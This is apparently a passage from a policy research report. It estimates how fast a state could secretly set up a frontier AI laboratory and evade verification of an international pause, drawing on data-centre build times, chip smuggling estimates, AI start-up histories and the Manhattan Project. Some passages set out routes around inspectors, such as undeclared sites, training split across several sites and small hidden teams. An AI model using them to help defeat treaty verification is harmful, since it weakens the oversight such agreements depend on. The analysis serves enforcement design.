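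Some buildings already have a grid connection, so they don't need generators on this scale. A former Foxconn factory in Lordstown, Ohio, which OpenAI plans to use, has a connected substation, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the site will draw up to about 300 MW. However, suitable buildings are scarce. According to a 2023 estimate, only about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW. Heavy industrial sites with enough power are more common, but they need new cooling and network equipment, and most of their owners are using the electricity for something else.

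### Redirecting a data centre that already runs

A working AI data centre already has chips, a building and electricity, so its owner only has to change what the chips do. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, which by then had more than 220,000 chips drawing over 300 MW. Anthropic expected to have access within the month, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site by June 1. On that assumption, the move took less than four weeks, not counting the negotiations.

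A state could order the same change in secret. Construction delays would not prevent this, so protecting a pause depends on knowing where the large sites are and checking the work they do. Inspectors might notice if a site's stated purpose didn't fit its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Redirecting chips also takes them away from their current users, and the owner of a busy commercial site would have to explain the slower service to customers. The state would avoid both problems by using a site it had never declared.

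| Starting point | Physical set-up | Training time in a 6-month pause | Training time in a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, grid power | 30 months | none | none |
| New site, own generators | 18 months | none | 6 months |
| Existing building, at the pace of Colossus 2 | 8 months | none | 16 months |
| Existing building, at the pace of Colossus 1 | 4 months | 2 months | 20 months |
| Running data centre | 1 month | 5 months | 23 months |

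With 100,000 H100s, each month of training adds about 10^26 FLOP. The table assumes that work starts on the first day of the pause, the chips arrive on time and trained staff are ready. The times for new sites are typical for the United States, while the others come from unusually fast companies working openly.

### What secrecy adds

Secrecy probably slows down buying and repairs more than anything else. An open builder can place one very large order with the manufacturer, hire any contractor in the region and call in the supplier's engineers when the network has faults. NVIDIA, for example, worked with xAI on Colossus from the start. A covert laboratory has to rely on fewer suppliers and can tell them less about what it needs, and mistakes take longer to fix when the people who understand the equipment can't visit. Teague and colleagues studied one unusual kind of hidden site and found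 that electricity and cooling were manageable, but that the constant hands-on maintenance was a severe obstacle. They concluded that only a well-resourced state could overcome it, and that doing so would take a lot of money and time.

Unlike a private developer, a state can also skip its own permits and go to the front of the queue for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that most delays in data-centre construction result from policy choices, and the six-day approval in Abilene is some evidence for this. So the four-year average wait for power in America is a poor guide to how long a determined government would wait. But a government can't shorten the queue for turbines or transformers unless it controls the factories that make them.

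Nobody has reliably estimated the net effect of secrecy on construction time, but it wouldn't have to add much for the work to outlast a short pause. If xAI's 122-day build had taken 50% longer, it would have taken up an entire six-month pause, not counting any time to collect the chips.

### Chips that nobody has tracked

A covert laboratory that builds its own site also needs chips that inspectors haven't counted. Smuggling is the best evidence that such chips exist in large numbers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's.

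Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that only a quarter of diverted compute is detected. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells per year, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. This gave about 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI then simulated many combinations of the uncertain inputs and averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion.

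The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble the chip trade. Two alleged schemes account for about 90% of the 282,000, and most of the allegations have yet to be proved in court. But an earlier estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had a median of 452,000 and a range that mostly overlaps with Epoch AI's.

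Even the low end of the range is enough for nearly three clusters of 100,000 H100e, so inspectors who relied on export records to count China's chips would start with a serious undercount. Most of the chips in the estimate are probably at work in ordinary Chinese data centres rather than in a secret reserve, and the government could find and declare them if it chose to. Buyers in China have paid up to twice the manufacturer's price, presumably to use the chips immediately, and selling them is legal there. The estimate stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

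A country with many scattered chips would still have to assemble them into a cluster. Much of the trade in smuggled chips is in small lots. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and many other sellers had only dozens to sell each month. At 250 chips an order, a cluster of 100,000 would take 400 orders. The chips would come from several generations and in servers from different makers. Because chips in a training run work in step, the slowest ones hold back the rest. They also need a fast network, which doesn't come with smuggled chips. In one standard design that Teague and colleagues describe, 8,192 chips need 292 precisely cabled switches, and a cluster of 100,000 chips is about twelve times that size.

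The biggest alleged schemes are more worrying because each involved tens of thousands of chips, many of them recent models already mounted in servers. A state that took over one of these supplies could skip much of the chip collecting, but it would still have to find a building with enough power and get the equipment working together.

### Newer chips and several sites

Newer chips make a hidden site smaller. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, and uses 239 MW. At that rate, a laboratory could match 100,000 H100s with about 40,000 processors and 86 MW. Huawei's chips need far more electricity for the same work. Horinger, which uses them, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Its 81,000 H100 equivalents use 170 MW, so 100,000 would take about 210 MW. A laboratory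 that had to rely on such chips would need a larger and more conspicuous site.

Chips' computing power per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. This would cut the electricity needed for a given amount of training by about a fifth over a six-month pause, and by about 60% over two years if the violator could get the latest chips. Because the level a violator has to beat stays fixed during a pause, the improvement matters much more in a long pause.

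Developers can also spread training over several data centres, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that Google already does this. Each site then needs a smaller building and less power, so many more existing buildings would be suitable. The laboratory could prepare the sites in parallel and start work at the first ones before the rest were finished, which might avoid the long wait for a large grid connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the growing success of this kind of training as a difficulty for inspectors.

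Splitting a cluster across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and data moves more slowly between sites than within one. This is mainly a problem for large pretraining runs, which have to exchange data constantly. It affects small experiments little, since each can run at a single site. Every extra site also needs its own technicians, and someone has to coordinate them.

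## How quickly open laboratories and secret programmes have been started

Besides a computing cluster, a covert laboratory would need researchers who know how to train models, training software, prepared data and managers. It could gather most of these while builders were still working on the site. New AI companies are the best guide to how long this takes, because dated records show when they started and how good their models were. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what a state can do in secret with wartime powers.

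The time a new company takes to produce a model near the frontier is a better guide to how long a covert laboratory would take to set up than the time to its first model. A new company can train a mediocre model within months by following published methods, but a covert laboratory would gain nothing from such a model, because it could use the best existing models during a pause. The time to a model near the frontier still includes months of training, which the set-up time does not.

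### Two fast starts in 2023

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July, with a founding team of 12 that included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in November, eight months after incorporation. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the team spent four months developing it, starting with a much smaller prototype. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) adds that the team trained the model from scratch and finished pretraining in October. The company didn't yet have its own data centre, and TechCrunch reported that it used tens of thousands of chips, perhaps rented from the cloud company Oracle.

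xAI's first model, Grok-1, was well short of the frontier. It scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Grok-1 was more than a year behind.

xAI reached the frontier with Grok 3 in February 2025, 23 months after incorporation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a version of Grok 3 scored 85% and the best competing model 80%, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*. The model had ten times the computing power of Grok-2, which xAI had released only six months earlier, as Built In's *Elon Musk’s New Grok 3 Model Just Launched* reported. That power came from Colossus, the Memphis cluster, which reached 100,000 chips about 18 months after xAI's incorporation. So xAI probably couldn't have done useful frontier training much before month 18. It isn't clear whether a more experienced team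 would have got there sooner, because the team and its computing capacity grew together.

DeepSeek already had chips when it started and still took about as long. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced available, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other companies in China had that many chips. High-Flyer also had engineers experienced in making large computers run efficiently, a skill for which American AI laboratories recruit from trading firms.

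In April 2023, High-Flyer announced a new laboratory, which became DeepSeek and released its first models seven months later, in November. DeepSeek became famous with its R1 model in January 2025, 21 months after the announcement, when it had roughly 200 people. CSIS judged its models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024, which would put the company about half a year behind the frontier.

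The final training run took up only a small part of those 21 months. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. It used about 2,000 chips, so the run took just under two months and must have begun around month 18. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could supply the same number of chip-hours in 28 hours. The reported total leaves out experiments and failed attempts, which often use far more compute than the final run, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had 50,000 newer Nvidia chips in total. Even so, DeepSeek probably spent much of the time working out what to train, and a new covert team would have to do some of that work too.

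### Meta's second attempt

Meta's reorganisation comes closest to testing how long it takes to set up the organisation when the equipment is already there. The company had chips, data centres, data and experienced staff, but critics panned its Llama 4 model in April 2025. In June, it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then offered researchers at rival companies pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). The unit had just under 3,000 people in October, after Meta cut about 600 jobs.

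The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, ten months after the Scale AI deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company rebuilt its AI systems "from the ground up" in nine months, faster than any of its earlier development cycles.

Meta's own test results deserve some suspicion, because it had used specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to raise that model's published scores. Independent tests reported in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) put Muse Spark behind only three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It scored 52, compared with 18 for the larger Llama 4 model, but was weaker at long tasks that require a model to act on its own. Meta then released two updates in four months but still trailed the leaders in August, when its latest version scored 54 on a revised scale and the top four models scored between 57 and 61 (Artificial Analysis,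 2026).

Meta described Muse Spark as small by design and said it matched Llama 4's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, so a shortage of chips probably didn't determine how long the project took. Meta hasn't published the dates of the training run. If final training, testing and release took three or four months, which is a guess, useful training began about six months after the decision.

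### Laboratories with plenty of money and no frontier model

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, and raised $2 billion that year. In May 2026, 15 months after its founding, the company gave selected partners an early version of its first model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It released Inkling, a model for general use, in July, but conceded that it was "not the strongest model available today, closed or open" (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*). By then, several employees had left for Meta, OpenAI and other firms. In October, the company's best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, less than half the scores of the top five models, which ranged from 54 to 58, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

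Reflection AI took even longer. Its founders started in March 2024, have raised about $4.6 billion, and expanded the company from about 60 people to about 230 in roughly a year, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. It released its first open-weight model, which scored 30, in October 2026, after 31 months. The 31 months overstate how long the company needed, because Reflection began by building coding tools and only later turned to training its own large models. It rents its compute for $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

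Safe Superintelligence is the most secretive of the three. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in June 2024, and it now has about $8 billion and only around 50 people. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found that it had published no model, product or paper in its first 29 months, partly because it doesn't intend to sell anything before it reaches superintelligence. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good its internal models are. But in July 2026, when Nvidia made an investment meant to multiply its compute by ten, the company announced, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). This suggests that it spent its first two years on research at a modest scale.

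FutureSearch expects all three to need years more. Its median dates for a frontier model are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. The ranges are wide, running from November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence, and another FutureSearch forecast for the same company has a median of early 2029. In these forecasts a frontier model must be among the best when it is released, so the companies have to catch up with rivals that keep improving. A pause would stop the frontier from advancing, so a covert laboratory with the same staff and money would reach it sooner than these dates suggest.

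These companies also chose hard or unusual problems. Safe Superintelligence has looked for new research directions, and Thinking Machines has worked on models that people can talk to more naturally. xAI and DeepSeek began by building ordinary language models. A covert laboratory in a hurry would probably do the same, so the histories of xAI and DeepSeek are better guides to how long it would take. Still, the slower companies show that money and famous founders aren't enough to get a model near the frontier in two years.

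### The Manhattan Project

In June 1942, President Roosevelt approved a plan for the US Army to take over construction for the atomic bomb project. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. Within days he approved the purchase of land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for plants to enrich uranium. In November, he and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer chose a boys' boarding school at Los Alamos, New Mexico, as the site for a laboratory to design the bomb.

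The first scientists arrived at Los Alamos in March 1943. The laboratory opened in April, ten months after Roosevelt's decision and seven after Groves took command, while builders were still at work. The scientists completed their first nuclear experiment in July, having saved time by bringing in particle accelerators from Harvard and the universities of Wisconsin and Illinois. The first bomb test took place on July 16, 1945, 37 months after Roosevelt's decision.

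The laboratory's opening is a better measure of set-up time than the bomb test, because much of the remaining two years went on producing uranium and plutonium. The first large reactor at Hanford, the Washington State site that made the plutonium for the test, didn't start up until September 1944. Los Alamos also had to reorganise in summer 1944, after its scientists found that their simpler bomb design wouldn't work with plutonium. A covert AI laboratory might also lose time to a failed approach, but if it already had its chips, it wouldn't need production plants like Oak Ridge or Hanford.

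When the project started in 1942, it drew on earlier work. American physicists had been studying the bomb for the government since 1939, British scientists had concluded in 1941 that it was feasible, and Oppenheimer had spent the summer of 1942 working through the theory with colleagues at Berkeley. Groves could therefore recruit people who already knew one another and understood the problem.

Los Alamos soon outgrew its plans. Oppenheimer first thought that about 100 scientists and technicians would be enough, and Groves planned for 300. By the end of 1943 about 3,500 people lived there, including families, and by the end of 1945 about 8,200. The whole Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, most of them building or running the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. A covert AI laboratory would need far fewer people.

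Groves also had powers that no company has. The government could take land without the owners' consent, and it gave some families near Oak Ridge only a few weeks to leave. The project could claim scarce materials ahead of other military programmes. When there wasn't enough copper for the magnets at Oak Ridge, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver. The Army also assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to Los Alamos. But Groves couldn't order the leading scientists to work there. He planned to make them Army officers, and dropped the idea after several of the scientists Oppenheimer most wanted objected.

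### The cases compared

The times below are in months from the start date, which is a company's founding or announcement, or the decision to begin.

| Laboratory | Start | People | In place at the start | Working facility | First result | Frontier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | 12 founders | money | about 4, probably rented | 8 | 23 |
| DeepSeek | April 2023 | about 200 by early 2025 | 10,000 chips, two data centres, engineers | at once | 7 | 21, about half a year behind |
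| Reflection AI | March 2024 | about 230 in 2026 | founders' experience | rented | 31 | not reached by 31 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | about 50 in 2026 | money, famous founders | rented | none published by 29 | unknown |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | about 30 at first | money, ex-OpenAI staff | rented | 15 | not reached by 20 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | just under 3,000 | chips, data centres, data, staff | at once | 10 | 10, slightly behind |
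| Los Alamos | June 1942 | 300 planned, thousands by 1945 | three years of research | 10 | 13 (first experiment) | 37 (bomb test) |

xAI and DeepSeek took almost the same time to produce their first models and about the same time to reach the frontier, although one company owned its chips and the other probably rented them. Meta needed less than half as long, and it was the only one of the AI laboratories that began with a large staff who had already trained frontier-scale models. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that experience saves more time than owning chips does.

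### Why the record may mislead

Companies that start fast and succeed get much more attention than slow ones. Inflection AI, founded in March 2022 by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and others, took about two years to bring a model close to GPT-4, and Microsoft hired most of its staff in the month it did so. The Manhattan Project is an even more selective example, since no country has built a first bomb faster. The Soviet Union took four years, from August 1945 to August 1949, even with spies' descriptions of the American design and Stalin's full support.

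Reported start dates are often too late. xAI counts its four months for Grok-1 from the company's public announcement, but Musk had already spent months recruiting. Founders talk to possible colleagues and investors before they register a company, and nobody records those conversations. A covert laboratory's set-up time would include this period.

Release dates have the opposite bias. After a company finishes training a model, it tests it, builds a product around it and waits for a good moment to announce it. A covert laboratory could use its model for research on the day training ended, so it would probably need a month or more less than the times in the table.

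Open companies can also advertise jobs and rent chips by the month, and their employees can tell friends where they work. A covert laboratory would have trouble doing the same, and secrecy makes recruiting and managing people slower. A state can make up some of the lost time by assigning staff, seizing a building or taking over a company's cluster. This can be fast in a war, as when Los Alamos opened seven months after Groves's appointment. A government that wanted to appear to observe a pause couldn't use those powers as freely, because people would notice.

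New companies can also copy the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes as mainly ways of catching up. A covert laboratory could do both during a pause, but to surpass the leaders' paused models it would have to find new methods or use much more compute. A team that had only copied others might not be good at this.

xAI's later history shows how hard it is to stay near the front. After Grok 3 it spent a long time in the second tier, and it drew level with one of OpenAI's best models only in August 2026, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). During a pause, a covert laboratory could fall behind only if another laboratory was cheating too.

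Today's AI tools might let a new team start faster than these histories suggest. Models could write most of its code from the first day, which should shorten the months spent building training software. But the companies founded in 2024 and 2025 had much better tools than xAI and DeepSeek did in 2023, and three of them still took longer to release their first models or haven't released one. Their research choices partly explain this, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tools make little difference.

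### Six to eighteen months

A reasonable estimate is that an unprepared laboratory would need six to eighteen months from the decision to build it to its first useful frontier training. The low end comes from Meta, whose new unit is estimated to have begun useful training after about six months. Los Alamos opened seven months after Groves took command, which supports a similar figure. Both began with experienced people, and Meta also began with all the equipment. A covert laboratory would need similar advantages to be ready in six months.

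xAI and DeepSeek set the long end. Each began the training that brought it near the frontier at around month 18, after starting with a small new team and learning by building weaker models. A government might be in this position if it had no frontier developer of its own, or if it left its best-known researchers in their jobs to avoid attracting attention. It could also take much longer, as Thinking Machines and Reflection have.

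The quickest route would be for a government to move a complete frontier team, along with its code and the weights of its best model, to a data centre that is already running. None of the cases followed this route, which could take less than six months because the team would have little left to learn or build. The move would also be unusually conspicuous if the team came from a closely watched company.

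The fastest companies convert an existing building in four to eight months, so the building would usually be ready before the organisation, which would take six to eighteen months to set up. Even if the organisation were ready in six months and the building in four, an unprepared violator would gain nothing from a six-month pause. A 24-month pause would leave it six to eighteen months to train models.

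## Organisational friction: recruiting and managing researchers in secret

Organisational friction is the delay from recruiting, vetting, relocating, coordinating and managing people, as distinct from the delay in obtaining equipment. A covert laboratory can have all the chips it needs and still be unable to train a model because its researchers haven't arrived, aren't yet cleared to see the work, or have never worked together. If this friction is large, a pause of several months is easier to enforce than it would seem from counting hidden chips alone.

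The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier training needs a sizeable team with practical experience.
2. Few people have that experience, and their employers and governments mostly know who they are.
3. Secrecy makes it slower to hire, vet, move and coordinate them.
4. So months pass between the decision to build a covert laboratory and its first useful work, even if the chips are ready.

The evidence for a long delay is fairly good when a laboratory has to recruit strangers, but much weaker when a government orders an existing team to continue its work elsewhere.

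### How many people a frontier model needs

The contributor lists that companies publish with their models give a rough idea of team size. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500 people. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek* counts 86 authors on DeepSeek's first model paper, plus 53 named helpers, 36 of whom labelled data. Of those 53 helpers, 40 became authors of later DeepSeek papers. A follow-up by the Hoover Institution found that the company's pool of authors had grown from 223 to 356 in a year. Only 31 people appeared on all seven of its papers, and the size of that core did not change while the pool grew.

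Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, has about 300 employees, according to KrASIA. Its Kimi K3 model finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported. So a company doesn't need thousands of people to get close to the frontier.

Some of Moonshot's 300 people presumably work on products, sales and customer support, which a covert laboratory could do without. But the staff count leaves out the suppliers' engineers and outside contractors whom an open company can call on. A covert laboratory would need perhaps 100 to 300 technical people to push past the frontier, including a few dozen who had done this kind of work before. It could try to improve an existing model with fewer.

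### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Published papers describe how to train a large model, but a written method is often harder to follow than it looks. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None got the laser working from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

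Much of the unwritten knowledge in AI is about what fails. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners who say that many ideas that work in small experiments stop working in large ones. Identifying the ideas that will still work takes expensive tests, and companies rarely publish the failures. A researcher who has watched several large runs can therefore save a new laboratory months of work and a lot of compute. A laboratory without such people would have to repeat the failures, probably with far fewer chips than the companies had.

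This knowledge does spread, though. The Hoover Institution could trace the careers of 271 DeepSeek researchers, and 145 of them had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 people in the core team. These researchers evidently learned how to train a strong model without working at an American laboratory.

Developers behind the frontier also learn from the leaders at a distance, and Epoch AI argues that this lets them skip much of the costly experimentation. A covert laboratory would therefore need experienced people most once it had passed the paused frontier and had nobody left to copy.

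### A small profession, and a visible one

Estimates of how many people could do this work vary, partly because they count different groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. It says the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds, but bases this on common belief. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* refers to hundreds to thousands of experts, including those who design and make chips. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter, with the companies' technical staff at the low end.

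If the critical group numbered 500 researchers, a covert laboratory would have to recruit one in sixteen of them to match the size of DeepSeek's core team. Colleagues would notice if that many left their jobs at once and stopped publishing and attending conferences. A government could avoid this by recruiting a few people from each of several companies, or by choosing capable researchers who are less well known. Both approaches would probably slow the work, because recruits from different companies would be strangers to one another and less well-known researchers would have less experience.

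Recruiting would be harder for an American covert laboratory than for a Chinese one. China has plenty of experienced researchers, and 70% of the DeepSeek contributors who had moved between countries ended up there. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that a large share of the frontier researchers at American companies are Chinese nationals. Foreigners can't get an American security clearance, so an American laboratory would have to do without some of the people who built the models it wanted to improve.

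### Hiring and clearing staff

In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how fast the US government could bring in outside AI experts during an emergency. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. One of them excludes anyone employed by a for-profit company, which rules out the staff of every frontier company. Another lets the government hire from companies, but its 2025 pay cap was about $163,000 a year. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employers, and lawyers have to resolve the resulting conflicts of interest before those researchers can start.

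Once hired, most of these experts would need a clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. LawAI puts the wait at several months for Secret, the middle level of classification. Top Secret clearance with access to the most closely held intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. Official and trade figures seem inconsistent because they count different things.

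| Source and measure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| ClearanceJobs: company staff, all cases, start to finish | 197 days | 243 days |
| Jones: government-wide, start to finish | 92 or 104 days | 205 days |
| Performance Accountability Council: investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | 40 days | 60 days |

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for workers with security clearances, breaks the 243 days down into 20 to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives two figures for Secret because the government revised the same quarter's figure from 104 days to 92 without explanation. The figures in the last row come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). They leave out the slowest tenth of cases and the wait for a decision, so they are a poor guide to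 when somebody can start work.

Many people start work before the final decision, however. The council estimates that about 80% of the workers it covers begin after a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and databases. That estimate includes many routine jobs, and only about half of the agencies had supplied data the previous quarter. Starting early may be less useful for secret work. Experts told LawAI that an interim clearance can save several months, but that some agencies limit access so tightly that the new person can do little.

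People who already have clearances can move much faster. A transfer within the Department of War takes up to two days, according to the council, although LawAI's experts described waits of weeks or months when people moved between agencies. A covert laboratory could therefore save the most time by recruiting people with clearances, but few frontier researchers are likely to have them, since most have spent their careers in companies and universities.

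All these figures come from a large bureaucracy following its normal rules. A government that had decided to break a treaty could give the project its own vetting office and put the project's 200 cases first. It would also have reason to vet those people more carefully than usual, because one unhappy employee could expose the project. China doesn't publish comparable figures and may be able to vet researchers much faster, especially if its security services already have files on them. The American figures are therefore better evidence that vetting takes time than of how long it would take in another country.

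To reduce the delay, LawAI proposes a reserve corps of experts who go through hiring and clearance in advance and stay in their ordinary jobs until the government calls them up. A government planning a covert laboratory could do the same, and most of the delay would then fall before the pause.

### Bringing private research under secrecy rules

A government could also leave researchers where they are and classify their work. The legal step may be quick. The US Atomic Energy Act makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the act a ready precedent for AI research, though such a scheme would have to survive constitutional challenges.

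Making the secrecy work takes much longer than declaring it. Somebody has to persuade or force the company's managers to cooperate, find officials to run the programme, and decide which work to classify. The company then has to separate the secret work from the rest, end most foreign collaborations, have its staff vetted, and replace and reassign those who fail. Meanwhile, other people refit offices and networks, train the staff in the new rules, and set up audits. Several of these jobs can go on at once, but the people who know the research best will have to help with most of them, which takes them away from research.

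Harris and Harris spent a year studying what a secure national AI project would require and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They concluded that many of the necessary security measures, especially those that need new technology, would take months to years to put in place. They also thought the leading companies would have to change their culture and management fundamentally. They set a very high standard because they wanted a project that Chinese intelligence could not penetrate or sabotage. A laboratory that only had to stay hidden through a six-month pause could settle for less security, but its risk of a leak would be greatest at the start, when its staff and procedures were new.

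### The cost of keeping staff in the dark

Secret projects usually practise compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person knows only what their own job requires. They do this because, as *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out, the risk that an employee will leak something rises with the number of people who know about it.

In a 1975 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy had endangered and slowed work on the Manhattan Project. Workers at Oak Ridge were preparing to handle purified uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because secrecy rules had kept them from learning how it behaves in water. At Los Alamos, a group of young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months.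 Part of that ninefold gain came from running several problems at once, so openness doesn't explain all of it. But Feynman recalled that the soldiers invented better methods themselves once they understood the purpose.

Oppenheimer had made a similar judgement about the whole laboratory. He held a weekly meeting where the scientists could discuss one another's work, although Groves disliked it. They could talk freely partly because they lived behind a fence in a remote place and the Army read their mail. A covert AI laboratory could copy this arrangement, but researchers would have to move there, and their absence would be harder to explain in peacetime.

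AI training is hard to divide up in this way. When a model suddenly stops improving mid-run, the cause may be bad data, a mistake in the code, a faulty chip or a change to the learning method. The people responsible for each have to compare what they see. If the rules keep them apart, every such problem has to go through the few managers who are allowed to know everything. The number of possible pairs of colleagues rises from 465 in a team of 31 to nearly 45,000 in a team of 300, so a large laboratory that restricts who may talk to whom soon depends on those managers for almost everything.

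Nobody has measured how much compartmentalisation would slow an AI project. A small laboratory could let everyone see the whole project, and would probably have to in order to work at anything like the normal pace. This makes a team of a few dozen people attractive, as does the ease of hiding it.

### Moving an existing team

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that a government would not have to recruit anyone, because it could order a working laboratory to continue in secret. The team would already be complete and have little left to learn. Security clearances would still take time, but the government could let most of the team start after a quick check, since it would need their help whatever the result.

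However, inspectors would know about such a laboratory before the pause started and would watch it more closely than almost anything else. Scher suggests stationing full-time auditors at the companies most able to break an agreement, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done with resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. He also suggests regular interviews with researchers and signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden work is going on. A government that moved the entire staff elsewhere would have to explain their absence, and if it moved only half, the rest would have to make the laboratory look normal and lie for their colleagues.

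Organisational friction depends on real inspections. If the parties to a pause merely promised to stop, a company could continue development in its own building with almost no friction.

### Whether researchers would take part

Scher expects a ban to reduce the total effort going into frontier research to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative, and it applies best to people considering breaking the law on their own. For researchers in a covert state laboratory, the work would be legal in practice, and perhaps patriotic and very well paid. They might still worry about prosecution abroad, about never being able to publish, or about the danger of the work itself. Some of the employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development would presumably be reluctant to take part, though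 they did not promise to refuse.

A government can also compel researchers to join by threatening their careers or refusing to let them leave the country. But compulsion does not make them work well, and a manager cannot easily tell whether a researcher who reports no progress is stuck or unwilling. Even with a world war to motivate his scientists, Groves gave up on making them Army officers when several objected. So willing researchers are probably worth waiting for, and in a large country a government could find enough of them. Unwillingness would shrink the pool and add some weeks of careful selection, but it is unlikely to stop a determined state.

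### Doing it with a small team

If a few dozen people could continue a known method, a government wouldn't have to recruit 300. Much useful research also needs little equipment. According to a study cited by Scher, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A shortage of compute can even encourage good research, because it gives laboratories more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, according to Epoch AI. Moonshot tells its staff that it competes globally with about 1% of its larger rivals' compute, though that is the company's own comparison.

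The other half of those advances needed more equipment, and the effect of several of the most important ones depends on the scale of training. A small group can invent a promising method without knowing whether it works in a frontier model. DeepSeek's core of 31 also had hundreds of colleagues to run large experiments, prepare data and maintain the machines. A team of 30 to 50 excellent researchers could probably improve an existing model through post-training, and the government could assemble it in a couple of months if the researchers were willing. The team would be less likely to manage a new pretraining run on a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips, which would require many more people or something that could do their work.

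### Teams that stay together during the pause

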